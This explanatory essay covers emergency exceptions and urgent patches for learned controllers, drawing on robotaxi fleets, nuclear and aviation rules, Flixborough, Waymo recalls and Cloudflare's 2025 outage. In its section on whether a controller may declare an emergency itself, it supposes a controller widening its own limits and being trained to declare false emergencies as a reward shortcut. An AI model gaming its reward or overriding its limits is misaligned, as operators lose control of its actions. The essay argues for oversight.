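The following rule is for the invented fleet of 800 robotaxis during a power cut. It lets cars cross junctions with dark traffic signals without first getting confirmation from a remote assistant.

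| Field | What to write | Entry for the blackout rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | The measurable event that allows the rule to start | The power company confirms an outage, and cars send more than 25 confirmation requests in one clock minute |
| Scope | Which machines, where and in what condition | Cars with all sensors working, inside the outage area marked on the fleet map |
| Permitted departure | The normal rule that changes, and how | Cars may treat a dark signal as a four-way stop without asking for confirmation |
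| Authoriser | Who can start the rule, and who stands in | The duty operations manager, or the duty safety engineer if she doesn't answer within five minutes |
| Compensating measures | Extra safeguards while the rule is in force | Top speed of 30 km/h; cars still ask if a person or an emergency vehicle is in the junction; no new trips start in the area |
| Expiry | When the rule ends, whatever happens | After four hours, with one renewal of up to four hours by the head of safety |
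| Exit criterion | The condition for ending the rule early | Power is back, and for 30 minutes cars have found working signals at 95 per cent of the area's junctions |
| Owner | The person who watches over the rule | A named shift engineer with no other duties, who checks the compensating measures every half hour |
| Log | What the company records | Start and end times, approvals, every crossing without confirmation and every intervention |

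The trigger requires both a surge of requests and an outage because either could mislead on its own. A parade can cause a surge, and an outage may leave the traffic signals working. Waiting for both takes time, and this fleet's queue builds up quickly. The company therefore has to write nearly all of the rule in advance, leaving only the area, the times and the names to fill in on the day.

A temporary rule should state where and when it applies precisely enough to leave little to interpret. For Fleet Week 2026, San Francisco planned to keep robotaxis out of part of its northern waterfront from 10 a.m. to 6 p.m., Friday to Sunday. CBS News' *San Francisco cracks down on where robotaxis can go during Fleet Week* lists the boundaries street by street. The rule should define the permitted departure from normal behaviour just as narrowly. "Cars may use their judgement at dark signals" is too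 broad, because it would also allow a car to drive through without stopping.

It is also useful to have one person authorise the rule and another check the safeguards. Under the American rule for waiving limits on working hours at nuclear plants, reproduced by FindLaw, in the usual case a shift manager must decide that the waiver is necessary for safety or security, and a supervisor must meet the worker face to face to judge whether he or she can still do the job. This separation helps because a manager who badly needs more staff is a poor judge of how tired a worker is.

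If the power is still off when the last renewal expires, the cars will go back to asking for confirmation at every dark signal and the queue will return. So the owner has to start withdrawing cars from the area well before then.

The log should contain enough detail to write a report afterwards. For example, US airport operators who deviate from certain requirements in an emergency must report the nature, extent and duration of the deviation within 14 days, according to a Virtual Virginia course page that quotes the regulation.

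### Who may depart from the rules

A nuclear plant's licence comes with technical specifications, which set operating limits and list the equipment that has to work. A clause in US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulations, 10 CFR 50.54(x), lets the plant's operators depart from these specifications without the NRC's prior approval when they must act immediately to protect the public. The NRC proposed the clause in 1982, and its documents from that year describe it as a clarification.

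eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, from the US government's online code of regulations, contains a counterpart for newer reactors that spells out the test. The action must be reasonable and immediately needed, and no permitted action that gives adequate or equivalent protection may be "immediately apparent". Operators therefore have to consider the lawful options first, but only for as long as the emergency allows.

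Paragraph (y) of the older rule requires at least a licensed senior operator to approve a departure. The NRC's draft notice *Clarified Requirements When Licensees Depart From a License Condition or Technical Specification* (2008) explains that more senior staff make the decision if they are available, and that they don't need an operator's licence or the agreement of anyone who has one. Some people in the industry had questioned this because a widely used template required the emergency director to get a senior operator's approval. The NRC replied that plants may adopt that stricter arrangement but don't have to.

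The stricter arrangement, which requires a second approval, seems better for a learned controller. The head of a robotaxi company outranks the safety engineer but may not know that the cars were never trained to perform a certain manoeuvre. The second approval takes a few minutes, which most fleets and plants can spare if the rule sets a deadline for the answer.

This emergency power does not cover departures made only for convenience. If following a plant's specifications would force a shutdown with no safety benefit, its operator has to ask the regulator for a notice of enforcement discretion. Under NRC staff guidance, the notice applies only for a specified period, and the NRC may still impose penalties for whatever caused the problem.

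Pilots have wider authority and often less time. Under 14 CFR 91.3 (eCFR, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command*), a pilot in an emergency that requires immediate action may deviate from any rule in that part of the code "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The pilot needs no approval and has to send a written report only if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) requests one. A pilot who deviates from an air traffic clearance must also notify air traffic control as soon as possible and get an amended clearance, according to the FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015).

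The phrase "to the extent required" limits how far a pilot may depart from the rules and for how long. A pilot with smoke in the cabin may break a speed limit on the way to the nearest airport, but not after the danger has passed. A rule this loose depends on a trained person who can lose their licence and would usually be in the crash. A drone's pilot isn't on board, but eCFR's *In-flight emergency* still gives the person at the remote controls this authority.

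California's emergency officials, by contrast, can restrict machines that belong to somebody else. *California § 38751* (2024), a state law reproduced by Counsel Stack, allows dispatchers, police officers and other first responders to send an *emergency geofencing message* that directs a company's driverless cars to leave or avoid an area. The official can identify the area by address, junction or coordinates.

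The law took effect on 1 July 2026. Within two minutes of receiving the message, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. It must also answer officials' emergency calls within 30 seconds. Whoever answers has to know the car's situation and be able to immobilise it, let the official move it, or move it as the official directs.

The two-minute limit applies only to the company's instruction. According to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), cars already inside the area must leave, but the law sets no deadline. A car 500 m inside the area that averages 5 m/s needs another 100 seconds on a clear road, and much longer in a jam. Firefighters still need the telephone line if a robotaxi is stuck in front of a burning building. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*,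 commenters objected that the draft regulations went beyond the law, and the department changed the definition of an avoidance area to match the law.

Agencies also need to prepare in advance, because a company has 30 business days to give an agency the information it needs to start sending these messages. A fire department that first asks on the night of a fire could wait six weeks. The company needs a way to verify messages, since anyone who could forge one could clear a district of robotaxis.

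Another state law will help officials draw the boundaries. From July 2028, it will require companies to notify local authorities of their vehicles' location and status during system-wide failures, according to Engadget's *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* (2026). The same law introduces local penalties for blocking emergency services for more than 30 minutes. However, the legal blog Inside Global Tech suggests that federal law may override the state's existing design requirements, such as the two-way voice device in each car.

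Widening a fleet's permissions takes far longer than restricting them. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a company needs approval before its cars can use new types of road, new areas or new hours, or exceed the permitted top speed by more than 15 miles per hour. For most cars, the application requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles. The department can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an imminent hazard.

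That leaves room for only small exceptions in an emergency. For example, a driverless lorry may take an alternate route when safety requires it to keep moving, but not for commercial reasons. If the detour conflicts with size or weight limits, the company has to make sure the lorry can park legally while someone checks whether it can use the route.

### Should the controller declare an emergency itself?

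A car that has lost its connection can't ask anyone for permission, so it is reasonable to let the controller declare an emergency if the declaration only makes it more cautious. The rules for newer reactors in the eCFR make a similar distinction. When a plant adjusts its output to follow demand on the grid, an automated control system may refuse demands that could threaten safe operation, but a licensed human must approve any emergency departure from the licence beforehand.

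The consequences of false alarms are a good reason for the difference. Suppose real emergencies that justify breaking a rule occur on one trip in 100,000, and a car's detector recognises 99 of every 100 of them but also reports a false one on one trip in 1,000. In a million trips, the detector finds about ten real emergencies and reports about 1,000 false ones. The false reports cause about 1,000 unnecessary stops if the car responds by slowing down and pulling over, but if it responds by entering a closed road, they create about 1,000 unnecessary dangers in exchange for about ten useful departures from the rule.

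Still, there is a case for letting a machine break some rules without approval, since oversight may have failed because nobody is available to approve anything. The FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2023) says that if an aircraft's pilot is incapacitated, an emergency autoland system may take over, deviate from the rules to meet the emergency, and land the aircraft at an airport.

Driverless cars in California already have a limited power of this kind. The state DMV's regulations require the driving system to obey traffic law "except when necessary to enhance the safety" of its occupants or other road users. A car may therefore cross a solid line to avoid hitting a child, a manoeuvre that no remote assistant could approve in time.

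Giving a learned controller a general power to widen its own limits is still a bad idea. The fault that cut off its overseers may also have corrupted its measurements, so the controller could mistakenly detect an emergency. Every car in a fleet runs the same software and could make the same mistake within minutes. If the controller earns reward for finishing trips, and declaring an emergency opens a shortcut, training will also favour declaring emergencies. Runtime assurance would lose its guarantee too, because the proof depends on limits that the learned controller can't change.

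It is better for people to write the exception in advance and for a simple program outside the learned controller to switch it on. The program could require evidence from two independent sources, allow one specific departure from the normal rules, and end it after a fixed time. The controller could request the exception but couldn't write or extend it. This doesn't help in an emergency nobody foresaw, when the car has to use its ordinary fallback. The fallback will sometimes be the worse choice, but an operator can test a short list of exceptions, unlike an open-ended permission.

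### Flixborough and the unreviewed change

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed a chemical plant at Flixborough in Lincolnshire, England, and killed 28 people. The plant made an ingredient of nylon by passing hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors in a row, each a little lower than the one before. In late March, staff had found a crack in the fifth reactor. The managers removed that reactor and had a temporary pipe built between the fourth and the sixth so that production could continue.

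The reactors' openings were 28 inches wide, but the pipe was only 20. It had two bends because its ends were at different heights, and there were flexible bellows at each end. A government-appointed Court of Inquiry, which reported in 1975, found that the staff had calculated whether the pipe could carry the flow and whether a straight pipe could withstand the pressure, but not the effect of the bends. Their only drawing was a full-size chalk sketch on the workshop floor.

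The missing calculation is short. The plant ran at about 8.8 kilograms-force per square centimetre above atmospheric pressure, which produces a force of about 35 tonnes over an opening 28 inches wide. The forces at the two ends of a straight pipe line up and cancel, but in the bent pipe they were offset and tended to turn it. The scaffolding under the pipe supported little more than its weight. The staff tested the pipe before start-up, but below the pressure at which the safety valves would open.

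The pipe lasted about two months. The inquiry concluded that the pipe gave way and released the cyclohexane, although some engineers have since argued that a smaller pipe broke first. No one disputes that the review was weak. The works engineer had left at the start of the year, the company had not replaced him, and none of the senior staff on site were trained to recognise the problem.

The original plant had gone through a proper design process, but the pipe had not, because everybody treated it as a quick repair to restart production. Although it was temporary, it had to withstand the plant's full pressure from the first day. Similarly, when a controller's limits are changed for only two days, the most demanding conditions may come in the first hour.

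The usual answer is *management of change*, a procedure that requires qualified people to review every modification, even a temporary one, before it takes effect. American process safety rules have required such a procedure at plants with highly hazardous chemicals since the 1990s. The written procedure must cover the technical basis for the change, its effect on safety, any new operating instructions, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. The plant must also train the affected workers before the change takes effect. The only exemption is for a replacement that meets the original specification, such as a new valve of the same type as the worn one.

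The exemption from review for identical parts, such as valves, is easy to misuse with a learned controller. A retrained model file needs a review because it can behave differently from the old one in any situation, even though it has the same inputs and outputs and fits in the same place. A raised temperature limit and a program that fills in the readings of a broken sensor also need a review.

A full review can take weeks, which is too long during a blackout, so a company can split it into two stages. Before the rule starts, someone who knows the controller spends ten minutes checking, in writing, what the rule affects, which other faults, rules and patches are active, and whether the fallback still works. A wider group then completes the review within about three days. If it doesn't, the company removes the rule. The short review would probably have been enough at Flixborough, provided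 that the reviewer was a mechanical engineer.

### The risk of switching off a safeguard

Many temporary rules switch off a safeguard for a while, which plant engineers call a bypass. Its risk is easy to estimate. Suppose a plant gets into a dangerous state once every ten years, or 0.1 times a year, and has a safeguard that fails one time in 100. The risk of an accident is then

0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year

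or one accident in 1,000 years. If the plant runs for 72 hours without the safeguard, every dangerous state in that time leads to an accident. Since 72 hours is 0.0082 of a year, the risk during the bypass is

0.1 × 0.0082 ≈ 0.0008

Three days without the safeguard therefore carry almost as much risk as a normal year, nearly doubling the year's total. After about 88 hours, the risk equals that of a normal year.

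A compensating measure can remove most of this risk. If an operator stationed at the equipment catches nine in ten dangerous states, the risk during the bypass falls to about 0.00008. The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Bypass | No compensating measure | A measure that catches nine in ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 72 hours | 0.0008 | 0.00008 |
| 72 hours, dangerous states ten times as frequent | 0.008 | 0.0008 |
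| 90 days | 0.025 | 0.0025 |

The middle row is often the realistic one in an emergency. The 0.1 a year is an average over mostly quiet years, but people tend to switch off safeguards when something has already gone wrong. If a storm makes dangerous states ten times as frequent, posting an operator only brings the risk back down to that of an unattended bypass in normal conditions.

Expecting a tired operator with other work to do to catch nine in ten is also optimistic. If the operator catches only half, a 72-hour bypass under normal conditions carries a risk of 0.0004. The substitute measure also must not depend on whatever caused the bypass, so a camera can't stand in for an alarm if both use the network that failed.

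For the blackout rule, the number of crossings matters more than the number of hours. In the earlier invented example, cars wrongly decided to cross at five of every 1,000 dark junctions, and remote assistants caught four of those five mistakes. Over 7,000 crossings, seven mistakes would go uncaught. Without any confirmations, all 35 would. The rule keeps requests about people and emergency vehicles, and if assistants could still catch three of every five mistakes through those requests, 14 would go uncaught. The manager then has to weigh seven extra mistaken crossings, most of them harmless at 30 km/h, against hundreds of cars standing in the road. The lower speed is worth keeping even if it doubles the time it takes to drive through the area.

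These calculations rely on estimated probabilities. An old chemical plant may have decades of records to base them on, but for a learned controller in conditions it has never run in, the demand rate is close to a guess. It is then best to try a pessimistic figure and see whether the decision changes.

### Making sure the rule ends

Airlines have a well-developed system of deadlines for flying with broken equipment. Each airline has a *minimum equipment list* for each type of aircraft, based on a master list that the regulator approves. The airline's list names the items that may be out of order at departure and the conditions for flying without them, such as an extra check by the mechanics or a lower altitude. Any other item the aircraft needs to be airworthy must work.

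In the American system, each entry also belongs to a repair category.

| Category | Time allowed for the repair, not counting the day of discovery |
| --- | --- |
| A | As stated in the entry |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

An airline with the regulator's authorisation can extend the three-day and ten-day deadlines, but not the other two. If it misses a deadline, the aircraft stays on the ground.

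The system works well partly because engineers and regulators set the deadlines before anything broke, when they were under no pressure to get a flight out. The airline also bears the cost of a late repair, so it has a reason to order the part. An operator of learned controllers could add a similar column of deadlines to its mode table, allowing three days for a missing independent monitor and perhaps a month for one of several spare sensors. The lists deal less well with combinations of missing items. Two items may each be safe to fly without but dangerous to lack together, so airlines have to consider how their unrepaired items interact.

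Some emergency rules need a longer phase-out because many people come to depend on them. In March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed manufacturers to make limited changes to ventilators, including their software, without first making the usual submission. It did the same for several other types of device during the pandemic. Ending these permissions overnight would have left hospitals with equipment of uncertain legal status.

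In March 2023 the FDA published a plan to phase these policies out over 180 days, starting when the public health emergency ended on 11 May. From the first day, manufacturers had to follow the normal rules for reporting injuries and malfunctions. After 90 days, they also had to register their sites and list their devices. The policies lapsed on 7 November. To keep selling its device, a company needed the FDA to have accepted its marketing application for review by then.

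Restoring the reporting duty first was sensible because it gave the FDA better information while the other exemptions were still in force. A company that has relaxed several rules for a learned controller could likewise restore its logs and alarms first. But the FDA wrote this plan three years after the first policies. A company that writes its exit plan together with the rule can avoid making promises to customers that it will have to break.

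A fixed expiry date does little to limit an emergency rule if the rule is easy to renew. Section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act lets the US Department of Energy order a power plant to run in an emergency. An order that may conflict with environmental law expires after 90 days at most, but the department can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, and the law doesn't limit the number of renewals.

In May 2025 the department ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, about a week before it was due to close. It renewed the order in August and November, and the three 90-day orders together covered almost nine months. The department argued that the region was short of reliable power, but Michigan's attorney general disputed that there was an emergency. The same department declared the emergency and decided at each renewal that it continued.

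Renewal should therefore be harder than the first approval. Only a more senior person can renew the blackout rule, and only once. For rules that last longer, the company could also require a new risk calculation, since a 72-hour bypass that grows to 90 days carries 30 times the risk. The person who renews the rule should see the total so far, because each extension looks small on its own.

Rules that tighten restrictions need the opposite default and should stay in force until someone lifts them. If such a rule expires too early, the controller returns to its normal limits while the danger is still there, whereas the early expiry of a loosening rule only means that the company loses some service. California's geofencing messages have this weakness because the official must state an initial duration, and if a dispatcher forgets to extend it during a long fire, the robotaxis can return. A reminder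 ten minutes before the message expires would be an easy improvement.

The state's motor vehicle department avoided the problem when it barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the restriction was imposed after cars repeatedly drove into construction zones, and that it lasts until the company shows that its corrective action works. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. The order has a trigger, a scope and an exit criterion, but no reported expiry date.

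That is the right choice for a safety restriction, but it can leave a company waiting indefinitely if nobody has to look at its evidence. A review date solves this by requiring the regulator to examine whatever the company has submitted and give reasons for continuing the restriction, which stays in force on that date.

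## Patching a controller that is in service

A temporary rule can stop a faulty controller from causing harm, but the fault remains until somebody changes the controller, its inputs or its limits. Operators may have to make that change in a hurry and with poor monitoring, so they can easily miss a new problem it causes elsewhere. They should usually start with the patch whose effects spread least, even if it doesn't fix the fault.

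### Ranking patches by how far their effects spread

Suppose the learned controller of a cooling plant closes its valves too far whenever the outside air is very humid. Its engineers could patch it in five ways, listed here from narrowest effect to widest. The times are rough guesses.

| Patch | In the cooling plant | What it can affect | Time needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow where the controller may operate | The backup takes over when humidity exceeds 80 per cent | Humid hours only | Minutes to hours |
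| Add an external limit | No valve may close below 30 per cent | Every hour in which the controller would close a valve further | Hours |
| Change its inputs or maps | Humidity readings above 80 per cent reach the controller as 80 | Every decision on a humid day, and anything else that uses the altered reading | Hours to days |
| Roll back to an earlier version | Last month's version returns | All behaviour, though engineers have seen it before | Minutes, if the old version is ready |
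| Retrain | The controller learns from new data about humid days | All behaviour | Days to weeks |

Narrowing the operating conditions suits an emergency because the engineers don't need to know why the controller fails. The restriction is also easy to check when monitoring is poor, since a humidity reading shows which controller should be running. The drawback is lost service or wasted energy.

An external limit is a few lines of code outside the network, and engineers can test it thoroughly in an afternoon. Like the clamp in the hotel system, it restricts correct actions as well as mistaken ones. On a cool night a valve may need to close to 10 per cent, and a limit that kept it from closing that far would overcool the building.

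Changing an input can cause hidden problems, even when the change looks small. Capping the humidity reading keeps the controller within conditions it handles well, but a monitor that receives the same capped value can no longer detect a very humid day. The engineers should cap only the copy that goes to the controller and log the original. Map changes, such as the blackout marks Waymo introduced in San Francisco, are easier to trace because they apply to known places. They still have side effects, since closing one street sends cars down another.

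A rollback is hard to place in the ranking because it changes everything the controller does but restores behaviour with a track record. If the trouble began with the latest update, rolling back is often a better first step than adding an untried limit. It won't fix a fault that the earlier version also has, and that version may lack other fixes or be unable to read newer maps.

Retraining is the only one of the five that could teach the controller to handle humid days well. But it needs data on the failure, which may be scarce, and a broad comparison of old and new behaviour, which is difficult when monitoring is poor. During retraining, the controller should usually run under a restriction that makes the wait tolerable.

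Even ordinary software updates take time to reach a fleet. After two incidents in Phoenix on 11 December 2023, Waymo updated its cars between 20 December and 12 January, according to Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024). The first cars got the fix nine days after the incidents, and the last got it after 32 days.

### Why retraining can break what worked

Retraining adjusts weights that the controller also uses in situations unrelated to the fault. If a fix cures 50 known failures but makes the controller fail in 0.1 per cent of a million ordinary situations, it creates 1,000 new failures, and nobody knows which situations they occur in.

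The trade could still be worthwhile if the 50 were crashes and the 1,000 were slightly jerky stops, so somebody has to look at what the new failures are, not just count them.

An overall score can hide the damage altogether. Suppose the old version failed in 10,000 of the million situations, and retraining fixes 2,000 of those but makes the controller fail in 1,000 others that it used to handle. Total failures fall to 9,000, so the score improves. Machine learning researchers call the 1,000 new failures *negative flips*. They matter for safety because staff rely on what the old version could do, and the mode tables and temporary rules are based on it.

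Engineers can keep the new actions close to the old ones, as the hotel system does. They can also mix old data into the training or freeze most of the weights. None of these methods bounds what the controller does in situations that the data leave out.

Hand-written features can conflict in a similar way. A feature that keeps a car out of a bus's way may make it pass the bus when it should wait. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped for a school bus and then drove on while its red lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, links this to features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles.

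Waymo finished installing a software fix in November 2025. A year later, the regulator opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported violations came after the installation was finished, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

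Waymo's fleet was growing and school districts had started looking for violations, so reports could have risen even if each car behaved better. The dates alone therefore don't prove that the patch failed. Violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be much more informative. Still, an operator should check how the cars behave before declaring a fix complete, even if every car has installed it.

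### Repairing a network with a bounded change

*Neural network repair* aims to correct chosen outputs of a network while keeping the change small in some provable sense. Much of this work uses networks built from units called ReLUs. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. So for any input, each unit is either on or off.

Matthew Sotoudeh and Aditya Thakur used this in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021). If the on/off pattern stays fixed, the output depends linearly on the weights of any single layer. A requirement such as "for these 50 inputs, open the valve at least 60 per cent" then becomes a set of linear inequalities, and a standard program finds the smallest change to that layer's weights that satisfies them all. Changing the weights would normally flip some units in later layers, so the method keeps an unaltered copy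 of the network to set the pattern.

A patch that changes the weights as little as possible can still change the controller's behaviour more than necessary. Suppose a network has one weight, which multiplies its input by 2. It outputs 20 for an input of 10, but the engineers need at least 30. The smallest repair raises the weight to 3, which also raises the output for an input of 100 from 200 to 300, even though no one had reported a problem with that output.

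*Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Feisi Fu and Wenchao Li, 2022) describes a repair method that leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small patch network that acts only around the faulty input. Suppose a cooling controller outputs 20 per cent power between 30 and 31 °C, where it should output 60. The patch adds 40 percentage points in that band and tapers to zero over half a degree on either side. Below 29.5 and above 31.5 °C the output is unchanged, so the engineers can concentrate their tests on the two degrees in between.

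This is close to an ideal emergency patch, but it works best on small networks. Each patch covers a region of inputs within which every unit either stays on or stays off. In a network with millions of units these regions are tiny, so a repair made for one camera frame of a flooded road may not apply to the next. Each patch also adds to the computation.

A common test case is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network has five inputs, 300 hidden units and about 13,000 parameters. The forecasting model in the hotel cooling system is about as small, so provable repair might be practical there.

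Zhe Tao, Thakur and colleagues (2023) went further in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, with a tool that changes several layers without adding parts to the network. They applied it to image classifiers as well as ACAS Xu. The tool guarantees the output throughout a region if the user lists the region's corners. ACAS Xu has five inputs, so a box around one set of input values has 2⁵ = 32 corners. With 20 inputs, a box has about a million corners, and a small picture has thousands of pixels, so the tool can't cover every slight variation of a picture. It can still handle a region spanned by a few chosen pictures. Tao and Thakur's 2024 method avoids listing corners by calculating bounds on the output, but such bounds tend to become loose in deep networks.

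Besides the problem of size, somebody has to state the correct output for the whole region to be repaired, which is easy for a temperature band and nearly impossible for "all images of water too deep to cross". The proofs also cover only single outputs of the network, so they don't show that a car is safe after a hundred outputs in a row. For a robotaxi, repair is therefore still more a research subject than something to use during a storm.

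### Waymo's flood recall

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek, and a crew recovered it days later. Electrek (2026) reports that another flood incident had occurred in the city about two weeks earlier.

On the same day, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep all 3,791 affected vehicles out of areas while faster roads there had a raised risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo's safety board decided on a formal recall four days later, and the company also paused its service in San Antonio.

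A rollback would probably not have helped. The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, which suggests that earlier versions had the same fault.

An external limit might have kept the car out of the creek. The car had already detected the water, so a simple rule could have made it stop whenever it detected water, without depending on a weather alert. But many puddles are harmless, and such a rule would stop the car for those too. FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters* describes a Waymo car in Austin that blocked a lane in early May at water that human drivers passed without trouble. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous. Still, blocking a lane is usually less harmful than being swept into a creek.

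The weather restriction failed in Atlanta a month after it began. On 20 May more than two inches of rain fell during the afternoon rush hour and debris clogged the drains. An empty Waymo car got stuck in floodwater before the National Weather Service had issued any flood warning, watch or advisory. Waymo told FOX 5 Atlanta that none of its other operational triggers had taken effect by then either (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*).

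Waymo said this was the only car in the city that needed recovery and a handful of others were "temporarily waylaid". One of those carried Rachael Knudsen, a videographer for The Atlanta Journal-Constitution. Her car got stuck three times, and a trip that should have taken about 20 minutes took two and a half hours. The car first went to shelter in a flooded church car park, and an agent had to reverse it out. It then entered a flooded road at normal speed and got out by itself after several minutes. Finally, it took the more deeply flooded of two lanes under a bridge, and an agent reversed it again.

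Her account suggests a second weakness. The recall concerns faster roads, but her car was in a church car park. A restriction limited to those roads might not have stopped it from driving into the other cars, even if the restriction had been triggered promptly.

Suppose a street floods 20 minutes after heavy rain begins, and cars need 15 minutes to get clear. The trigger must then act within five minutes of the start of the rain. An official alert that comes after half an hour is 25 minutes too late, even if every car obeys it. The restriction relied partly on official alerts, which forecasters write for the public, who can mostly see the water for themselves.

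A company could respond faster by using local rain gauges, or by closing an area to the whole fleet as soon as one car reports standing water. The second method doesn't protect the first car, but it would also work for floods that rain didn't cause. Waymo did not answer when the newspaper asked how a car would respond to a burst water main.

After the Atlanta flood, Waymo paused service there and in Austin, Dallas and Houston. In Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk*, Bryant Walker Smith called a pause the responsible choice in the short term, but said a robotaxi service has to work in bad weather eventually. He thought Waymo needed more data on floods, probably from a lot of driving, some of it by supervised humans. A restriction makes that data harder to collect, because cars that stay out of the rain record no examples of it. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution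 reported that service in the paused cities resumed about a week later.

Waymo reduced its San Francisco fleet ahead of the storm of 18 November, but at least five cars were still stranded on flooded streets, according to the mayor's count in Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). Waymo paused the whole service before the next storm.

Seven months after the car went into the creek, there seems to be no public evidence of a completed fix, though Waymo may have improved the software without announcing it. The recall report says only that Waymo is developing a final remedy. NHTSA's acknowledgement of 11 May, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), marked the remedy as not supplied and required an amended report. In late November, Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*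 (2026) still described Waymo's response as tighter weather limits and work on further software safeguards.

The same problem has occurred outside floods. On 6 November Waymo restricted its cars to keep them out of closed freeway lanes, but three more entered such lanes three days later, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

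Cloudflare carries and filters traffic for many websites. Its outage of 5 December 2025 involved hand-written software, but the company published an unusually exact account of how an urgent patch went wrong.

Cloudflare's engineers wanted to protect customers from a newly disclosed weakness in React, a popular tool for building websites. Cloudflare's filter holds part of each incoming request in memory to inspect it, and the engineers were raising that amount from 128 kilobytes to one megabyte. They rightly released this change gradually (Cloudflare, 2025).

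They then noticed that an internal testing tool couldn't handle the larger size. Nobody needed the tool just then and it didn't affect customers, so they switched it off. They did this through a different system, which sends settings to every server within seconds and has no gradual release.

Staff switched the rule off with a *kill switch*, a mechanism for quickly disabling a faulty rule. They followed the written procedure and had used the kill switch many times, but never on a rule that runs other rules. The software correctly skipped the rule, then looked for its results, found none and crashed. The error had been in the code for years.

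| Time (UTC) | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 08:47 | The switch-off goes out |
| 08:48 | It has reached every server |
| 08:50 | Automated alerts lead staff to declare an incident |
| 09:11 | Staff start to reverse the change |
| 09:12 | All traffic is back to normal |

The affected customers accounted for about 28 per cent of Cloudflare's web traffic. If Cloudflare had first applied the switch-off to 1 per cent of its servers, the failure would have hit roughly 0.28 per cent of traffic. The alarm was raised within three minutes, so even a ten-minute pause after that first step would probably have prevented most of the damage.

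The engineers took care with the change that looked risky but made the trivial-looking one quickly. Operators of learned controllers could easily do the same if they test a new model for weeks and then edit a threshold on every machine at once. They should therefore release every change gradually, including changes to settings, maps and limits.

Cloudflare already knew this from an outage on 18 November, which had also spread through the whole network. *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025) traces that outage to a change in database permissions. The company was working on gradual release for settings but hadn't finished. After the December outage, it froze all changes to the network until it had better ways to limit and reverse them. It set out the remaining work in a plan called "Code Orange: Fail Small", published on 19 December (Cloudflare, 2025), and later announced that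 the work was complete.

*Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), a commentary by a reliability engineer, defends kill switches because operators need ways to change a system's behaviour when it behaves unexpectedly. It adds that every such feature adds complexity and can fail in new ways. That seems right, and is a reason to test a kill switch on each kind of component before an emergency.

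If a settings file is corrupt, Cloudflare's software will now either return to a known good state or let traffic through unchecked. The second option is often acceptable for web requests, but letting a learned controller's commands through unchecked removes the protection its operators most need. A controller should therefore use only the known good state or its backup.

### Minimum checks for an urgent patch

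Even an urgent patch needs regression tests, a small first release, a stop signal and a tested rollback. If there is no time for these, it is better to narrow the controller's operation further and wait.

**Regression tests** check that the patched controller still handles the situations the old one handled well. Testing only the known failures misses side effects in other situations. If a patch causes failures in 0.1 per cent of ordinary situations, the chance that n randomly chosen tests all miss them is 0.999ⁿ. That chance is about 61 per cent with 500 tests, and reducing it to 5 per cent takes about 3,000.

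A program can feed the same recorded situations to the old and new versions of the controller and pick out the cases where their actions differ. People then review those cases, starting with the largest differences, instead of judging 3,000 results by hand. Recordings can't show what would have happened after a different action, so the important cases also need to run in a simulator. The tests should include the faults present and the temporary rules in force that day, because the patch will have to work alongside them.

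**A small first release** limits the harm from faults the tests miss. Suppose each car in the example fleet of 800 makes 20 trips a day, and normally one trip in 1,000 ends with a stuck car. The company first installs the patch on eight cars, which make 160 trips a day, and halts the release if two of those trips end with a stuck car on the same day.

If the patch is harmless, this gives a false alarm on about 1 per cent of days. If the patch leaves a car stuck on one trip in 50, the company has an 83 per cent chance of catching it on the first day. If it only doubles the normal rate of stuck cars, the chance is about 4 per cent. Even with half the fleet on each version, it would take several days to be reasonably sure of a doubling. A small release therefore protects against severe faults, but finding smaller ones requires a longer comparison.

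The conditions of a trial matter as much as its size. Running a flood patch on eight cars through a dry week can reveal side effects on normal driving, but it provides no evidence of how the patch performs in a flood.

Staff should set the threshold for the stop signal before the release, when nobody has an interest in explaining away bad results. The signal should also halt the release when data go missing, because a patch that crashes the logger would otherwise show no faults.

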